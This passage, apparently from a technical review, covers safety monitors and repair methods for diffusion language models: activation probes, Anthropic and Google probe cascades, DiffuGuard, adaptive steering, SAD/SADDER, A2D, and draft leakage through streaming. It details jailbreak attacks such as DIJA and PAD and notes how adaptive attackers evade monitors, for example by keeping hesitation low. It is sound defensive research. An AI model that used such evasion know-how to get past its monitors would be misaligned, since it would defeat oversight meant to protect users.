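The monitor's error rates are still too high for it to block answers by itself. On WildGuardMix with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the averaging version caught 85% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 6.4% of safe ones. With LLaDA-2.0-mini, it caught 74% and wrongly flagged 8.3%. WildGuardMix is deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer errors.

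### Signs that never reach the text

Anyone reading the drafts can see when a refusal appears in one and disappears in the next. In *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026) looked for changes that don't show in the text. They compared how refusals develop step by step in the two kinds of model and found that the sampling method strongly affects safety, separately from what the model has learned.

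Rahimi and colleagues also derived a signal, called SRI, that tracks how close the model's internal states are to refusal at each step. In some harmful answers, the internal states appear to move partway back toward refusal, though the text shows no sign of it. They call this "incomplete internal recovery". A detector built on the signal also worked on kinds of attack it hadn't trained on. They describe its accuracy as competitive with the best existing defenses, at less than a hundredth of the computing overhead.

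*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* reports something similar in autoregressive models. Some attacks suppress the signal that normally leads to a refusal, but an earlier activation pattern often survives, and a detector can look for it.

A masked model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and computes a hidden state for each one before filling any in. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues trained one linear classifier on these states in LLaDA-8B-Instruct and another on the hidden states of the prompt. Without a detector, 63.3% of attacks succeeded on average. The prompt classifier reduced this to 11.3%, and combining the two classifiers reduced it to 3.3%, while the model refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests. Each classifier caught attacks that the other missed.

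This is better evidence for internal monitoring than the small gains from averaging over steps. It also suggests that some of the benefit doesn't depend on following the trajectory, since the detector reads only the model's first pass.

### Probe-first cascades at Anthropic and Google

Companies already use probes on autoregressive models, usually as the first stage of a cascade. The probe screens everything, and a slower, more accurate classifier examines only what the probe flags.

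Cunningham and colleagues describe the successor to the Anthropic system that Sharma and colleagues tested. A linear probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at each token. When its score passes a threshold, a guard model reads the question and answer together, and the final score is a weighted average:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{guard}}.$$

In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the guard model. The next table compares this system with the three before it. A "serious break" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

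| System | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) | Serious breaks per million attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One guard model that reads both sides | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small guard model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a guard model | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Adding the probe cut the cost to about an eighth of the previous cascade's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. It is less clear that the probe made the system harder to break. The system with the probe was broken once in 198,000 attempts. At the previous cascade's rate, that many attempts would produce one or two breaks on average, so the difference between the rates could easily be luck.

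There is some evidence that the probe detects things the guard models miss. On about 7,000 stored attempts to extract weapons information, the probe's scores agreed less with a guard model's scores than two guard models' scores agreed with each other. The probe and a small guard model together let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

Google has also put probes into the public versions of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade passes a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, although the error bars overlap, and it cost about a fiftieth as much.

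Google's error rates vary widely with the kind of prompt and the design of the probe. The "selected probe" in the next table scores ten-token windows and keeps the highest score. The "averaging probe" is a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt.

| | Selected probe | Averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
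| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by another AI model missed | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in very long prompts because the harmless text diluted the signal from the harmful part. D²-Monitor also averages over all positions. Liu and colleagues tested it on answers of up to 128 tokens, half of one DiffusionGemma block, so dilution could be a problem in longer answers. An operator could reduce it by scoring short stretches of each draft, as Google's selected probe does.

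For a diffusion model, the equivalent cascade would run a probe while the model refines each block, and a guard model would read only the committed blocks that the probe flagged. This would mainly save computing power, because an ordinary check on the final text delays it by less than a tenth of a second. However, the guard model would not check the harmful blocks that the probe missed.

### Whether the text really lacks the evidence

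Liu and colleagues also compared D²-Monitor with a text-only guard model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Trained on the same prompts, the guard model scored 89.9 on WildGuardMix and 90.4 on ToxicChat, against 89.5 and 90.3 for D²-Monitor using LLaDA-8B-Instruct's activations. After training on WildGuardMix alone, the guard model did clearly better on the other two datasets, scoring 80.4 against 75.3 on ToxicChat and 74.5 against 70.5 on OpenAI-Moderation. For judging prompts, then, the activations provided no information that a trained guard model couldn't get from the text, and D²-Monitor's advantage is that it needs less computation.

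Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly, on autoregressive models, in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They gave models a question with a hint or a hidden instruction, and trained monitors to predict whether the hint or instruction had changed the model's answer. Some monitors read the activations from the original run. Others read activations from the same model processing a transcript that had been altered by paraphrasing the text, changing its formatting or adding a system prompt.

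The monitors with the original activations did best every time, but their AUROC (the probability that a monitor scores a random positive example above a random negative one) was at most 0.014 higher than that of the best alternative. Most of what these monitors used was therefore available to anyone with the transcript and a copy of the model. The advantage of having the original activations was larger on questions where paraphrasing changed the model's behavior.

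That doesn't settle the question for diffusion models, because the final text doesn't record every step that produced it. In a plain masked model, the activations at each step depend only on the prompt and the current draft, so someone could recompute them from a full set of saved drafts, but not from the final answer alone. DiffusionGemma also passes its earlier predictions from step to step through self-conditioning, so its activations may contain information that isn't in the current draft. A good test would compare a probe on the whole trajectory with one that reads the finished answer in a single fresh pass. Liu and colleagues' comparison with the last step comes close to this test, and the difference was a few points at most.

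### Prompt labels and draft labels

The biggest weakness of the D²-Monitor results is that the labels describe only the prompts, not the answers or the drafts. Each prompt has a single label, safe or unsafe, and every step of the trajectory gets that label. The probe may therefore just be recognizing the prompt, which stays visible to the model at every step.

This would cause two kinds of error even if the monitor predicted its labels perfectly. First, it would flag harmless answers to harmful questions, including refusals. For at least 84% of the malicious prompts that Mishra and colleagues studied, flagging the prompt would have stopped a harmless answer. Second, it would miss harmful answers to innocent questions. "How do I clean a shower?" is a safe prompt, so the monitor would pass the answer "Always mix bleach with vinegar".

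Labels on smaller pieces help in autoregressive models. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labeled chunks of conversations with AI agents, each a single request, action or explanation. A language model judged whether each chunk was harmful using only the conversation up to that point, and left unclear cases unlabeled. A refusal therefore counts as harmless even when it follows a harmful request.

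The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, against 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. The probe also flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations in a test set full of security work, and 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. When Alfano and colleagues trained the same kind of probe with one label per conversation, it got better at recognizing that a conversation contained harm but worse at locating the harm. Even with chunk labels, the probe was better at spotting harmful requests than replies that gave harmful help.

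Cunningham and colleagues had only one label per exchange and changed the training loss to compensate. Their probe scores every token, and the loss weights token $t$ by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{z_t/\eta}}{\sum_{k}e^{z_k/\eta}},$$

where $z_t$ is the probe's smoothed score and $\eta$ controls how sharply the weights favor high scores. Take a harmful exchange with just two tokens, scored −2 and +2. With $\eta=1$, the first gets 1.8% of the weight and the second 98.2%. The probe can thus rate an innocent opening as harmless at almost no penalty, as long as it scores the harmful part highly. In a harmless exchange, the same weights put nearly all the penalty on the probe's worst false alarm.

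A developer could apply this to denoising steps by giving each step the label of the finished answer. The hard case is a draft like "Always mix bleach with vinegar", which became a warning in one of the earlier examples and was the final answer in the other. The same words would be labeled "safe" in the first example and "unsafe" in the second. A probe could get both right only if the activations showed that the model was about to revise the draft. Labeling each draft by how often its completions turn out harmful, much as StreamGuard does for unfinished answers, would require far more computation during training but no extra computation when the probe is in use.

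*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), whose detector triggers remasking, found that the harmfulness signal in LLaDA's hidden states is weak in early steps and strong in late ones. D²-Monitor has to wait for the last step to take a majority vote, so in practice it gives its verdict at about the same time as a check on the final text.

### Other models, access and attackers

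The four models in the D²-Monitor study and the one that Hazimeh and colleagues studied all use masks. In uniform-noise models such as DiffusionGemma, early drafts consist mostly of random words, and the hidden state of each random word goes into the average. Engels and colleagues expect standard tools for studying activations to work on DiffusionGemma because most of its architecture is an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models. But they leave that analysis to future work, including whether parts of the model specialize in early or late steps.

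The settings would need to change too. In one test with 32 steps, Liu and colleagues found that the best limit for one version of D²-Monitor was 24 hesitant steps. DiffusionGemma averages about 12 steps per block, so that version would almost never use its larger probe. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't require retraining, and D²-Monitor still outperformed the baselines when the researchers varied the number of steps on LLaDA. However, they didn't test whether its margins can be interpreted the same way under a different kind of noise.

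A probe also needs access to the model's activations. Anyone can get these from LLaDA or DiffusionGemma, but Mercury's customers see only text, so Inception would have to run the probe for them. A probe also fits only one version of one model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that operators routinely fine-tune models or reduce their numerical precision, and either change can shift the activations that a probe relies on. A text-based guard model doesn't depend on the model's activations.

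The access requirement also makes a probe more complicated to run than its small amount of arithmetic suggests. Alfano and colleagues held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, this reduced the server's output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own chip reduced the drop in output to 0.6%.

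Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal states than its output. Tests so far partly support this. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had beaten a model's other safeguards, and their probe cut the success rate from 8.3% to 0.6%. But the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who do adapt. Liu and colleagues warn that such attackers could target D²-Monitor by writing prompts that keep hesitation low, so that the larger probe never examines them.

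## The case for correcting unsafe text during generation

When a guard model or a probe flags an answer, an autoregressive system has to stop, or go back to an earlier point and discard everything written since. A diffusion language model can instead mask the unsafe words and replace them, keeping the text on both sides. If the draft hasn't left the server, the user sees only the corrected version. For example, changing the last word of "Always mix bleach with vinegar" to "water" would give the user ordinary cleaning advice, whereas halting would leave them without an answer.

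Researchers have mostly tested this idea on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safety training. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of these prompts that lead to an unsafe answer. Four attacks come up repeatedly below. Prefix and PAP are general attacks, while DIJA and PAD target diffusion models.

### Whether drafts correct themselves

Nobody would need a repair method if models reliably fixed their own unsafe drafts. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* examines this in LLaDA, using harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. The researchers scored each token by how closely its hidden state matched a pattern typical of harmful text. A token counted as risky if its score was above the normal range for harmless text when the model committed it. They then checked how many risky tokens were still above that range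 later on:

| | After 32 steps | After 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 80% | 72% |
| Attacks that failed | 64% | 60% |

Committed words can't change here, but their hidden states can, because those states depend on the surrounding text. "Vinegar" might stop looking risky once "Never" appears at the start of the sentence, but the study suggests that this is uncommon. Most risky tokens also stayed risky when the attack failed, so a single token that stays risky is weak evidence that the answer will be unsafe.

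### DiffuGuard: early randomness, then repair

*DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the order in which masked models commit words. These models usually commit their most confident predictions first. A jailbreak can make both refusal and compliance likely, and if the compliant words are slightly more probable, the model commits them first and they influence the words committed later. When LLaDA chose positions at random instead, attack success on the WildJailbreak prompts fell from 24.0% to 20.7%, but the model's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic, also fell, from 74.7 to 63.9.

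DiffuGuard therefore concentrates the randomness in the early steps. If the model's confidence in its candidate for position $i$ is $c_i$, the position's score at step $n$ of $N$ is

$$(1-\alpha_n)\,c_i+\alpha_n R_i,\qquad \alpha_n=\alpha_0\Big(1-\frac{n-1}{N-1}\Big),$$

where $R_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The positions with the highest scores commit. With $\alpha_0=0.3$, the setting for LLaDA, a candidate with a confidence of 0.7 outscores one with 0.9 about 14% of the time in the first step. Halfway through, $\alpha_n$ has fallen to 0.15 and the weaker candidate can no longer win.

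The second part, called audit and repair, applies only to the first block:

1. The software computes the model's average hidden state for the full prompt and for the bare request inside it. It measures the gap between the two as one minus their cosine similarity, which is zero when they point the same way.
2. If the gap is above 0.1, the software masks 90% of the block's tokens, chosen at random.
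3. The model fills the blanks again in eight extra steps. The software prevents each position from taking the token it held before.

Both hidden states come from the start of generation, so the audit evaluates the prompt, not the block's text. It also needs the request on its own, which a live service would have to extract from the prompt.

Across four models and six sets of attacks, DiffuGuard reduced average attack success from 47.9% to 27.8%. A short instruction reminding the model to act responsibly reduced it to 33% without changing the decoding, and the two together reduced it to 14.7%. The parts of DiffuGuard help against different attacks. On LLaDA, the DIJA attack succeeded 52% of the time against the full method and 98% of the time without the repair step. Removing the randomness did not change DIJA's success rate. DiffuGuard lowered the GSM8K score from 74.7 to 71.7, and Li and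 colleagues describe the added delay as negligible.

The LLaDA answers in these tests were 128 tokens long and formed a single block, so the results don't show how well repairing the first block protects a longer answer. DiffuGuard was also much weaker against attackers who adapted to it. On Dream-7B with the reminder switched on, the standard PAD attack succeeded 37% of the time, while a version adapted to the audit succeeded 85% of the time.

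### Adaptive steering and remasking

Based on the persistence study, its researchers developed a method that acts both before and after the model commits words. The first part is steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a hidden state to shift what the model predicts. The researchers prepare two of these lists, called directions, in advance. The gating direction is the average difference between the model's hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. The steering direction is the average difference between its hidden states for a refusal and a harmful answer to the same prompt.

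At each step, the software measures how far the draft's average hidden state lies along the gating direction. Call this score $s_t$. It sets a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1, and the gate controls how strongly the software shifts each masked position $j$:

$$g_t=\text{clip}\Big(\frac{s_t-\tau}{\delta},\,0,\,1\Big),\qquad h_j\leftarrow h_j+g_t\,\alpha\, r\, v_{\text{steer}}.$$

The threshold $\tau$ is 7 for LLaDA, $\delta$ sets how gradually the gate opens, and $\alpha$ and $r$ set the size of the shift. If $\delta$ were 2, a score of 6 would leave the draft unchanged, a score of 8 would apply half the shift, and a score of 9 or more would apply all of it. A harmless draft therefore changes little.

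The second part comes after the first block of 32 tokens. A linear probe like those in the previous section, with about 4,000 parameters, estimates the probability of harm from the block's average hidden state. If the estimate is 12% or more (the threshold used for LLaDA), the software masks the whole block and 80% of the user's prompt. The model then fills in both, with steering still on.

The researchers averaged attack success over Prefix, PAP and DIJA:

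| Model and benchmark | No defense | Safety reminder | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, JailbreakBench | 41.4% | 50.7% | 22.7% |
| LLaDA-8B, HarmBench | 50.4% | 50.5% | 24.9% |
| LLaDA-8B, StrongREJECT | 47.5% | 50.2% | 25.6% |
| Dream-7B, JailbreakBench | 18.5% | 15.8% | 17.3% |
| Dream-7B, HarmBench | 21.3% | 14.7% | 19.3% |
| Dream-7B, StrongREJECT | 21.0% | 17.4% | 18.5% |

On LLaDA, the method cuts attack success roughly in half. More than half of the improvement on JailbreakBench comes from the Prefix attack, whose success rate fell from 32.7% to 0.7%. The DIJA attack still succeeded 63.4% of the time, down from 85.5%. On Dream, the gains are small, and the reminder works better than the method.

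Masking the prompt accounts for much of the effect. Without it, DIJA's success rate on LLaDA rises back to 82%. But once the model has refilled four-fifths of the prompt, it may be answering a different question. That's a good result if the request was harmful. After a false alarm, though, a user could get a fluent answer to something they never asked, and a test that only counts refusals would treat it as a success. LLaDA's refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, while its GSM8K score fell from 82.5 to 73.0. One possible explanation is that false alarms scrambled the arithmetic questions.

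The timing results are the best evidence for intervening during generation. DIJA attacks on Dream succeeded 59% of the time when the check came a quarter of the way through generation and 76% when it came at the end, because by then the model had already written the rest of the answer to fit the harmful part. Timing matters only to an operator who wants to correct the answer, since an operator willing to delete it can do so at any point. A single check added 19.5% to the computation on LLaDA. Checking every block added 39.4% and lowered DIJA's success rate from 59% to 53%.

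### Steering away from known unsafe text

The methods so far need a signal that something has gone wrong. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, instead adjust the model's predictions using a collection of texts it should avoid. Their method, SAD, starts from a simple identity. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the current draft belongs to an unsafe text. The model's prediction for a position is then a mixture of two others, one for safe texts and one for unsafe texts:

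$$p_{\text{model}}=(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{safe}}+\pi\,p_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

Solving for the safe prediction gives

$$p_{\text{safe}}=p_{\text{model}}+\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\big(p_{\text{model}}-p_{\text{unsafe}}\big).$$

Suppose the model gives "vinegar" a probability of 30%, the word's probability in unsafe texts is 80%, and the draft has a 20% chance of being unsafe. The chance that the draft is unsafe divided by the chance that it is safe is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, so the corrected probability is $0.30+0.25\,(0.30-0.80)$, or 17.5%. If the draft is almost certainly safe, the correction is close to zero.

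With exact values of $\pi$ and $p_{\text{unsafe}}$, this correction would remove unsafe text altogether, but nobody knows those values in practice. SAD estimates the unsafe prediction from 500 to 1,000 reference texts. It compares the draft with each reference position by position, gives the closest matches the most weight, and averages the words they have in the blank positions. A hand-tuned strength setting replaces the unknown part of the exact weight. The correction runs only in the early steps, typically the first quarter, because later corrections damage the text without making it much safer. Yusuf and colleagues say the result is "not a safety certificate".

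The matching is quite literal, so a reference that makes the same point one word later hardly matches the draft. Kinds of harm missing from the collection have no influence on the correction. The gains are correspondingly modest. On prompts that tend to draw toxic text, SAD cut unsafe outputs from 19.8% to 14.8% for LLaDA's base model and from 38.4% to 32.6% for MDLM, an earlier masked model. On WildJailbreak, it reduced the PAD attack's success rate against LLaDA-8B-Instruct from 45.6% to 29.6%, but DIJA's only from 59.5% to 57.4%. With the correction active for 64 of 256 steps, LLaDA produced 18% fewer answers per second.

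SAD also had a large side effect on refusals, which dropped from 87.4% to 6.6% when Yusuf and colleagues gave LLaDA-8B-Instruct the WildJailbreak prompts without any further attack. Attack success hardly changed (4.6% before, 4.2% after), so according to the judge, the model was now responding to these requests without giving harmful help. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which would miss refusals worded differently. In some other tests, Llama Guard flagged more answers after they added SAD. They suspect the guard model was reacting to the change in style but can't rule out a real loss of safety.

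A follow-up from October 2026 corrects fewer words. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Strike Back*, compare the hidden state at each position with two averages, one from harmful answers and one from safe answers. Their method, SADDER, applies the SAD correction only where the hidden state is closer to the harmful average. If $m$ is the midpoint between the averages and $v$ points from the safe one to the harmful one, the test for position $j$ is

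$$(h_j-m)^\top v>0.$$

The next table gives results for LLaDA's base model on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and very high values usually mean the text is incoherent. "Best of eight" means writing eight complete texts and keeping the one with the best safety score.

| Method | Unsafe texts | Perplexity, harmful prompts | Perplexity, harmless prompts | Passes through the model |
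|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 21 | 18 | 32 |
| SAD | 32.4% | 29 | 30 | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 42 | 18 | 32 |
| Adapted early version of adaptive steering | 22.4% | 225 | 22 | 62 |
| Best of eight | 19.0% | 21 | 20 | 256 |

SADDER is safer than SAD here and leaves harmless text almost unchanged. On a second set of prompts, from BeaverTails, SAD was safer (27.1% against 29.9% for SADDER). The simplest method, best of eight, gave the safest texts on RealToxicityPrompts and kept them fluent, but took eight times the computation. An operator could reduce the computation by writing a new version only when a check fails, as in block-by-block checking.

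SADDER has also been tested on uniform-noise models, the family that includes DiffusionGemma. These models can change any word at any step, so SADDER checks every position at every step. On the research model UDLM, it lowered the unsafe rate from 68.5% to 45.9%, slightly below SAD's best result of 47.4%, while generating more candidates didn't help. On Duo, another research model, SAD was safer than SADDER at every strength, and choosing the best of eight candidates was safer than both.

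Neither method protects much against DIJA. On Dream, SADDER reduced DIJA's success rate from 82.0% to 77.7%. A version that begins with ordinary SAD did better against PAD, cutting PAD's success rate from 51.7% to 42.7%. That version also reduced Dream's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 55.5% to 17.9%. But harmful answers to XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 0% to 6.9%, so the model also lost some refusals the operator would have wanted.

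### When repair breaks the text

The adaptive steering paper also reports tests of DiffuGuard on JailbreakBench. DiffuGuard reduced average attack success from 41.4% to 33.5% for LLaDA-8B but raised it from 18.5% to 42.2% for Dream-7B.

DiffuGuard, a safety method, more than doubled the share of Dream's outputs that the judges classified as unsafe, but mostly by turning answers into gibberish. The researchers counted an output as broken if it was empty, repeated a token more than three times, or contained tokens that were neither English nor numbers. Between 89% and 97% of Dream's outputs under DiffuGuard were broken, depending on the attack. Only about 8% were intact on average, so at least 34 of the 42 percentage points must come from broken text. This is still a serious failure, but it isn't the same as giving attackers more usable instructions.

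In the SADDER study, Yusuf and colleagues found similar damage when they ran DiffuGuard on Dream with 100 HarmBench requests under DIJA. They scored every answer with two judges:

| | Unsafe, HarmBench judge | Unsafe, Llama Guard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.0% | 80.7% | 11 |
| DiffuGuard | 33.3% | 84.0% | 537 |
| DiffuGuard, rewriting only positions that began as blanks | 69.3% | 81.3% | 47 |

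DiffuGuard stopped most of these attacks according to one judge and none according to another. Repairing only the positions that began as blanks kept the text more readable but lost most of the benefit.

The original DiffuGuard tests look far better, with DIJA's success rate on Dream falling from 99.2% to 6.9%. But the judge's instructions in those tests classified filler and irrelevant content as safe, so a garbled answer counted as a success for the defense. This probably explains a good part of the disagreement. The researchers also reviewed 200 samples per dataset by hand and found large reductions for PAD, but they checked whether the model attempted to refuse, which is little evidence of whether the rest of the answer was readable.

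LLaDA's text was more coherent under DiffuGuard, but the two teams measured very different effects on its accuracy. Li and colleagues found a loss of three points on GSM8K. In the adaptive steering tests, the score fell from 82.5 to 12.7. Those tests used blocks of 32 tokens instead of 128, which may have contributed to the larger drop. An operator would need to measure accuracy with the model and settings they plan to use.

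### A2D: ending the answer from any position

The alternative to repair is to make the model stop by itself. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, do this by retraining it. Language models use a special token to mark the end of a text, and A2D teaches a masked model to predict that token wherever it finds a blank in harmful text:

1. Take a prompt and an answer from a set of 30,000 labeled examples, and mask a random share of the answer.
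2. If the answer is harmful, train the model to put the end marker in every blank.
3. If the answer is safe, including a safe answer to a harmful prompt, train the model to restore the original words.

For example, given "Always (blank) bleach with (blank)", where "mix" and "vinegar" are hidden, the model would learn to predict the end marker in both blanks. Because the share of masked words varies from almost none to almost all, the model trains on drafts from every stage of generation. By contrast, Jeung and colleagues found that ordinary safety training changed LLaDA's predictions strongly in the first few steps and then hardly at all, whether the model wrote from left to right, by confidence or in random order.

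They tested A2D on HarmBench requests under five kinds of attack, including DIJA:

| Model | Average attack success, before and after | DIJA, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 60.2% → 6.8% | 82.9% → 1.3% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 58.4% → 9.1% | 82.7% → 3.5% |
| Dream-7B | 40.2% → 2.8% | 84.4% → 0.0% |

LLaDA-8B lost little ability after A2D training. Its average on general-knowledge tests went from 66.6 to 66.2 and on mathematics and science reasoning from 41.4 to 40.6, while its coding average rose from 32.6 to 35.0. A2D caused no false refusals on XSTest. Results were mixed on 70 long, harmless prompts that sound harmful. LLaDA-8B answered 47% of these after the training, down from 56%, but LLaDA-1.5 answered 54%, up from 46%.

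The training also makes the end marker usable as a monitor, because its probability rises when a draft becomes harmful. The software can read that probability at every step without a separate probe. Jeung and colleagues used it to stop generation early on LLaDA-1.5. In the first denoising step, the software reads the end marker's probability at the leftmost blank and stops if it is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the system rejected 520 harmful requests from AdvBench six times faster than normal and wrongly refused 1.6% of harmless XSTest prompts. With a threshold of 0.8, it was 19.3 times faster, with a modest rise in refusals. D²-Monitor, by comparison, produces its result only after the last step.

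The speed-up applies only to requests that the system rejects, so it saves little time if most users ask harmless questions. Checking only the first step can't catch harm that emerges later, so the system still relies on the model to end those answers partway through. A2D also requires access to the model's weights, so Mercury's customers couldn't apply it themselves.

### Choosing between repair and a stop

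Separate studies tested three of these methods on LLaDA-8B, using the DIJA attack with JailbreakBench. The attack succeeded 1.3% of the time against A2D, 63.4% against adaptive steering and 76.5% against DiffuGuard. The settings differed (A2D's answers could be four times as long, for example), but these differences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Stopping has a basic advantage against jailbreaks because a harmful request often has no good answer for a repair to produce.

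Repair should be most useful when the answer to a harmless question contains one dangerous sentence, as in the bleach example. The main experiments in these papers don't test this case. Their safety tests start from harmful requests or toxic openings, and their tests on harmless prompts measure refusals, accuracy or fluency. A better test would insert harmful passages into answers to ordinary questions and check whether the repaired answer is safe and correct.

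A repair can also remove only part of the harm. In one example from the SAD paper by Yusuf and colleagues, a jailbreak asked Dream for a public campaign against hiring people with disabilities. With SAD switched on, the model rewrote the campaign's first objective as raising awareness of negative stereotypes about disabled people, but the second was still to increase the "inclusion of able-bodied candidates in the workplace". Llama Guard classified the answer as safe, which the researchers think was a mistake. A partly repaired answer may be harder to catch than the original because the harmful part is surrounded by acceptable sentences.

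Banning the original words doesn't prevent this either. DiffuGuard could stop the model from writing "vinegar" in the same position again, but the model could write "ammonia" instead, which also produces toxic gas when mixed with bleach. A guard model therefore has to check a repaired block before release, and if the block fails that check too, ending the answer is safer than trying again.

Speed is a weaker objection. On Dream under the DIJA attack, DiffuGuard raised the average number of passes through the model by about 50%, from 92 to 137. Eight extra steps would take DiffusionGemma about 0.11 seconds, a delay a chat user would hardly notice.

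Stopping also has a downside for the user. In one of Jeung and colleagues' examples, the model wrote a sentence agreeing to explain how to smuggle contraband, then filled the rest of the answer with end markers, so the user would see only that sentence. An operator can replace the fragment with a standard refusal message, or use a decoding rule like the one in *Beyond Token Positions*, which commits refusal words that persist through the early drafts. But if the question is harmless and only one sentence of the answer is bad, a refusal withholds an answer that a good repair could have saved.

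## Whether unfinished drafts expose harmful content

Repairing an answer or checking its final text protects users only if the earlier drafts stay on the server. If a user's computer receives "Always mix bleach with vinegar" and then a corrected sentence, the dangerous instruction has already left the server. Whether drafts expose harmful content therefore depends on both what they contain and who receives them.

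| Who receives the drafts | Example | What a check on the final text protects |
|---|---|---|
| Only the server | An operator runs DiffusionGemma and sends finished blocks | Everything the user receives |
| A program outside the server | A company's app requests drafts from Mercury but shows users only the final text | The user, but not the app or its logs |
| The user | A web page displays each draft as it arrives | Only the final text, after the drafts have gone out |

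### Mercury's two streaming modes

Customers of Inception's Mercury API can choose whether to receive drafts. Inception's *Streaming & Diffusion* describes two modes for Mercury 3. Ordinary streaming sends the answer in blocks of refined text, each added to the ones before it, so an ordinary prefix moderator can check the text as it arrives. The other mode, which developers turn on with the "diffusing" setting, sends the intermediate denoising steps, and each message contains the full text as it stands at that point.

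The setting is meant to let people watch the model work. It is off by default, according to Inception's *Create a chat completion*. In *Introducing the Inception API*, Birnbaum describes the output as blocks of noisy tokens that the model steadily refines, and notes that customers don't pay for the noisy tokens. Inception launched the API with this option for a coding model and still offers it for Mercury 3. Inception has closed Mercury 2 and 2.5 to new users.

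A program between the user and the model can also request drafts. LiteLLM, a gateway that gives developers one interface to many companies' models, passes the "diffusing" setting to Inception.

Inception's sample program for web pages replaces the text on the screen with each new draft, so the user sees a single answer that keeps changing. Its Python sample prints each draft below the last and leaves them all in the terminal. In the web example, every draft still reaches the user's browser, where the user could save it.

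Inception doesn't document any moderation of these drafts. The API reference lists "content_filter" among the reasons a reply can end but doesn't describe a filter or specify which text a filter would check. Inception's *Terms of Use* (2025) prohibit dangerous and harmful uses of the service and disclaim liability for errors in the models' outputs.

In ordinary streaming, a monitor appends each new message to the text so far. If it did the same with full drafts, it would check several versions joined together, which no user would read as one text. Both modes put the text in the same field of the message, so a customer who adds a monitor has to make sure it handles that field correctly for the mode the developer selected.

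### Why a check on the final text comes too late

Blocking the final text achieves very little if drafts go out as the model writes them. DiffusionGemma normally stops refining a block once its top predictions repeat, so if an operator streamed those predictions, the second-to-last draft would be identical to the final text. A guard model could then withhold the block as harmful, but the user would already have a complete copy. Inception doesn't explain when Mercury stops refining, but the late drafts of any model that refines text gradually should be close to the final answer. The log of released text therefore has to include every draft that leaves the server.

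Drafts may change too fast for anyone to read. On an H100 chip, DiffusionGemma produces a new draft about every 14 milliseconds. A screen that refreshes 60 times a second shows a new image only every 17 milliseconds, so some drafts would never appear. Even a sentence that stayed in place for eight drafts would be visible for only about a tenth of a second. Someone who just wants an answer would see a flicker and then the final text, so a harmful draft poses little risk to them.

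But the speed doesn't stop someone who wants the hidden text, because a program can save every draft. Suppose Mercury took 12 steps per block of 256 tokens, as DiffusionGemma does on average. An answer of four blocks would then arrive as 48 messages. Each message repeats the earlier blocks, so together they would contain about 31,000 tokens, or roughly 120 kilobytes of English text. Any laptop can store that, and Inception's Python example already prints every message.

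Software can also act on a draft by accident. One of Inception's sample voice assistants turns each sentence from Mercury into speech as soon as it is complete. The assistant uses ordinary streaming, so it speaks only refined text. If a developer switched on "diffusing", the assistant could read a dangerous sentence aloud before Mercury corrected it.

An operator who only wants the visual effect can create it safely by checking the finished answer, covering the approved text with random symbols and then gradually removing them. At the speed of these models, the wait for the finished answer would usually be under a second.

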